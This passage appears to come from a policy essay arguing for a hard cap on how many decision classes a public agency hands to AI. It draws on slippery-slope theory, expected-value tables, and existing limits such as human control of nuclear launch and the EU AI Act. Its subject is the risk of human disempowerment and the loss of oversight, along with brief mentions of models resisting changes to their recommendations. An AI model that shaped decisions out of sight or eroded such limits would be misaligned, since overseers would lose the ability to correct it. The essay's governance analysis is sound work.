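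Precise limits also encourage evasion. Officials can stay under a cap by merging classes, by approving AI decisions unread, or by letting AI do everything up to the final choice, which a person then makes. In the last case, the person's signature shows who is accountable but not who shaped the decision. *The autonomy paradox* (2026), a World Economic Forum opinion article by a company executive, gives the example of a recruiter who approves a shortlist after AI has ranked the candidates and summarised the evidence.

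The software's supplier may also have shaped the options an official sees. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026), a researcher at the Bank for International Settlements, tested whether AI models would reverse a recommendation when the circumstances gave them a legitimate reason to. Park compared an open model before and after alignment training, the stage in which a developer teaches a model values such as honesty and harm avoidance. The trained version was much less likely to change its recommendation. Some of that rigidity is deliberate and useful, since it also makes a model less likely to do something harmful when a user pushes for it. But an organisation can only rewrite its instructions to the model, not undo the supplier's training, so an official who signs every decision may still be choosing from options that her agency doesn't control.

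Finally, a cap is hard to defend against a request for just one more handover. If the cap is 400 and an official asks for a 401st, we have to admit that 401 would have worked just as well as a limit. But anyone who raises the cap for that reason will have no grounds to refuse a request for a 402nd.

### How a line slides

Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, defines a slippery slope as any case in which a decision that a person likes makes it materially more likely that *other people* will later make one that she opposes. A common reply to worries about such slopes is that if we can stop now, we can stop later. Volokh objects that different people may be deciding by then.

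The first decision can make the next one cheaper. Volokh imagines a vote on street cameras in which 20% of the public want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want both. In each group that wants cameras, 30% object to the expense. A proposal for cameras with face recognition would win only 42% of the vote, but one for plain cameras would win 56%. Once the cameras are up, adding face recognition costs nothing extra, and 60% vote for it, though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance. By voting for the cameras, the people who wanted only plain ones have helped bring about the result they most wanted to avoid.

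Delegation has the same structure. The agency pays for the contracts, data links and training during the first 400 handovers, so the 401st may cost almost nothing.

A decision can also shrink the group that would have resisted the next one. In another of Volokh's examples, handgun owners make up half the voters, and 52.5% of all voters oppose a ban on handguns. A law then makes guns harder to buy, and owners fall to 40% of voters. Opposition to the ban drops to 47%, although neither owners nor non-owners have changed their views. Staff who still decide cases by hand are probably the people most likely to defend a cap on delegation, and each handover to AI leaves fewer of them.

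Small changes attract little resistance. People have limited time for politics, so they ignore a minor proposal or defer to institutions they usually trust. Reporters would rather cover a novel change than the sixth or seventh in a series, and opponents don't want to look like extremists by fighting over something trivial. Volokh suggests a presumption against even small changes in areas where the later steps would be serious. Supporters could overcome it by showing a large benefit, but one unit of value would not be enough.

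The cap itself may encourage delegation. Volokh argues in *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* that people who see that a rule exists tend to conclude that the reasons behind it are probably sound. Officials at stage 250 might take a cap of 400 as an expert finding that 400 handovers are safe, and hurry to use up the allowance.

A middle position may also collapse because it is too much work to administer. In *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, Volokh notes that the US Supreme Court once came within one vote of abolishing the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because the test for obscenity was so hard to apply. A rule that AI may decide "only simple cases" is much harder to apply than a limit of 400, because somebody has to judge which cases are simple. An overworked office might well let AI make that judgment too.

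Volokh's remedy is a limit that later decision-makers can't easily remove, such as a constitutional right. It can make the early steps *easier* to take. Without it, voters may reject a modest measure that most of them like, because they fear where it will lead. Likewise, if the agency's staff trust the cap, they have less reason to fight the first handover. But they shouldn't trust it completely. Volokh thinks the US Constitution slowed the growth of federal power but did not prevent it.

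### A cap for the agency

The agency first has to choose what to count. Because AI can easily shape a decision that a person signs, a class of decisions should count as delegated if AI either makes them or selects the options that officials see. Park's experiment suggests a check for doubtful cases, in which the agency gives the system a legitimate reason to recommend something else and sees whether it does.

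To choose the cap, suppose again that the first 500 handovers are safe and that each later one is equally likely to be the one that triggers disempowerment. A cap of 400 then yields 400 units of value and loses at most 100, the value of handovers 401 to 500.

Giving up those 100 units protects against a mistaken estimate. Going from 400 to 500 would gain 100 units, but hitting the trigger on the way would lose 2,000. Stopping at 400 is therefore better if the officials think there is more than a 5% chance that the danger lies in those hundred steps. Few people could honestly put the chance lower than that for an institution they had never seen fail.

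The margin also protects against overruns. Departments may delegate more than they report, or finish projects that were under way when the agency reached its limit. Each handover past 500 gains 1 unit but has an expected loss of 4. The table shows the agency's expected result if it keeps exactly to its cap and if it overshoots by 60 classes.

| Cap | Kept exactly | Overshot by 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 units | 360 units |
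| 400 | 400 units | 460 units |
| 450 | 450 units | 470 units |
| 500 | 500 units | 320 units |
| 600 | 200 units | 20 units |

A cap that is too low loses 1 unit per class, and one that is too high loses 3. If the agency expects to overshoot by more than 25 classes, a cap of 400 is better than a cap of 500. On these figures 450 does slightly better than 400, but only if the danger begins at 501, and 400 leaves more room for error in that estimate.

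Officials who gain from each handover shouldn't be able to raise the cap. A legislature or an outside board could hold that power, and it should be able to lower the cap at once but raise it only slowly. If the board may add at most 20 classes every two years, the cap can't pass 500 until the twelfth year. These rules also guard against changing standards. Suppose officials at any stage are comfortable with 50 more handovers. Those at stage 400 would accept 450, and those at stage 450 would accept 500, so a cap based on their comfort would never prevent further handovers. The board also shouldn't rely on the agency's AI for advice about raising the cap, given how often analysts in the Claude Code trial sided with their agent.

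The agency must also show that it can take decisions back. Once a year, its staff could spend a month handling 50 randomly chosen delegated classes without AI. They should handle all 50 at once, because a few spare people could cover any one class on its own. If the staff fail, the board doesn't raise the cap, and the agency takes back classes until they pass. The test is a safeguard in case the agency has counted the wrong thing. It would be expensive, and the public would get slower permits for a month each year.

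### Limits that governments and companies have drawn

Real limits on AI vary a great deal in what they restrict. Several of the best known don't restrict delegation at all.

| Limit | Effect on delegation | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons use (United States and China) | Limits it, by ruling out one handover | Either government |
| Human oversight under the EU's AI Act | Limits it within each high-risk system, with no cap on the total | EU legislators |
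| Incident deadlines of 72 hours (New York) and 15 days (California) | None directly; companies must report accidents | State legislators |
| 14-day wait before a new model does capabilities research | Slows it | Anthropic |
| Six-week delay in training the next model | Slows the arrival of a more capable model | Anthropic |

The nuclear statement comes closest to a bright line because it names one decision and gives AI no part in it. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), the national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement before.

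Two years later, the limit covered more decisions but was less precise. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the US treasury secretary's account of a meeting between President Donald Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. He said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. People can argue about which operations are "major" in a way that they can't argue about whether a weapon is nuclear. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since an officer with only ten seconds to approve a target is still involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

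Neither statement is binding. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow AI that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but have made no formal commitment to renounce it. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents.

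The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to disregard the system's output or stop the system, and must be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Most of this is a standard rather than a rule, because a court would have to decide what counts as "effectively". The Act does set a rule for systems that identify people from a distance by their face or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border work. The number two is as arbitrary as 400, but an inspector can check whether the rule was followed. The Act would still allow an agency to delegate all 1,000 classes, as long as each system had its overseers. The Act's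 timetable is also open to change. The oversight duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for systems like those used in hiring.

The American state laws show that the exact number can matter little. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York will require large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours from January 2027, while California has allowed 15 days since January 2026. California's deadline is five times as long but serves the same purpose. Nobody could prove that 72 hours is right and 80 is wrong, but both states' deadlines are far better than "promptly" because a regulator can tell when a company has missed them. Reports under these laws may reveal that delegation has gone badly somewhere, but the laws don't stop a company from delegating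 more.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive announced two limits the company had set for itself. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. This limits delegation for two weeks, though older models can continue the research, and the limit then lapses regardless of what the company has learned. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

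In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's six-week training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The estimate could be well off, but the delay was never likely to hold back the whole field by much, because smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic and the delay doesn't bind its competitors. It could still be worthwhile if the company makes good use of the time.

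### The case against a cap

A cap gives up guaranteed benefits to avoid an uncertain harm. In the agency's case, a cap of 400 sacrifices 600 units. If disempowerment would mean a loss of 2,000 units, the cap is worthwhile only if the chance that full delegation ends in disempowerment is above 30%. If the loss would be 20,000 units, the chance must be above 3%. Someone who puts the chance at 1% should reject the cap on either figure. The forgone units may also matter a lot to particular people, such as a family waiting months for a housing decision that AI could have made in a day.

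Rivals who ignore the cap are a more serious problem for firms and armies than for a permit office. Competing firms or armies might accept a shared limit if they could check on one another. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain why such checks are harder for AI than they were for nuclear weapons. Under a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured the neutrons that warheads gave off to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. No comparable instrument exists for AI. Even a complete log of an army's commands would not prove that an officer had made a decision rather than confirmed one made by an AI.

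Fast technical change also makes agreements go out of date. Perry World House thinks people overstate this obstacle, because what matters is how quickly armed forces can absorb AI, and they absorb it slowly. That seems plausible for large organisations with long training cycles, but it is less reassuring about software that a supplier can update overnight.

Schelling's history gives some reason to think that restraint can survive without inspectors. During the 1960s the Soviet Union officially denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet it spent heavily on aircraft for conventional bombing, which would have been useless if war was bound to turn nuclear. Schelling regards this, together with NATO's own conventional build-up, as real arms control that neither side acknowledged. Institutions that delegate to AI could do something similar by paying for staff who can work without AI.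 Rivals can observe training exercises and payrolls more easily than they can inspect software, and nobody would keep such staff for long unless they meant to be able to use them. The comparison is weakened by the fact that both superpowers feared nuclear war, whereas a firm may not fear delegation at all.

The hardest objection is that AI may decide better than people. If it does, a cap gives the public worse decisions in 600 classes for the sake of a principle. One can reply that even if people decide worse, the cap preserves their ability to notice and correct mistakes, including mistakes about what the agency is for. An AI's skill at deciding permits is little evidence that it is right about the agency's purpose.

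The reply has limits, because the cap forgoes more benefit as AI improves. If each handover were worth 5 units instead of 1, keeping the margin between 400 and 500 would forgo 500 units. The margin would then be worthwhile only if the officials saw more than a 25% chance of danger in those hundred steps, compared with 5% before. At some point the board ought to raise the cap, so it would be a mistake to adopt one that nobody could ever raise.

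When the board considers an exception, it should watch for the tactic in Dulles's example. Schelling writes that someone who dislikes a line may try to cross it when crossing hardly matters, so that the line is no longer in the way when it does. The harmless 401st class is such an occasion. The board can still let AI help in a flood by granting an exemption that expires after 30 days unless the board votes to renew it.
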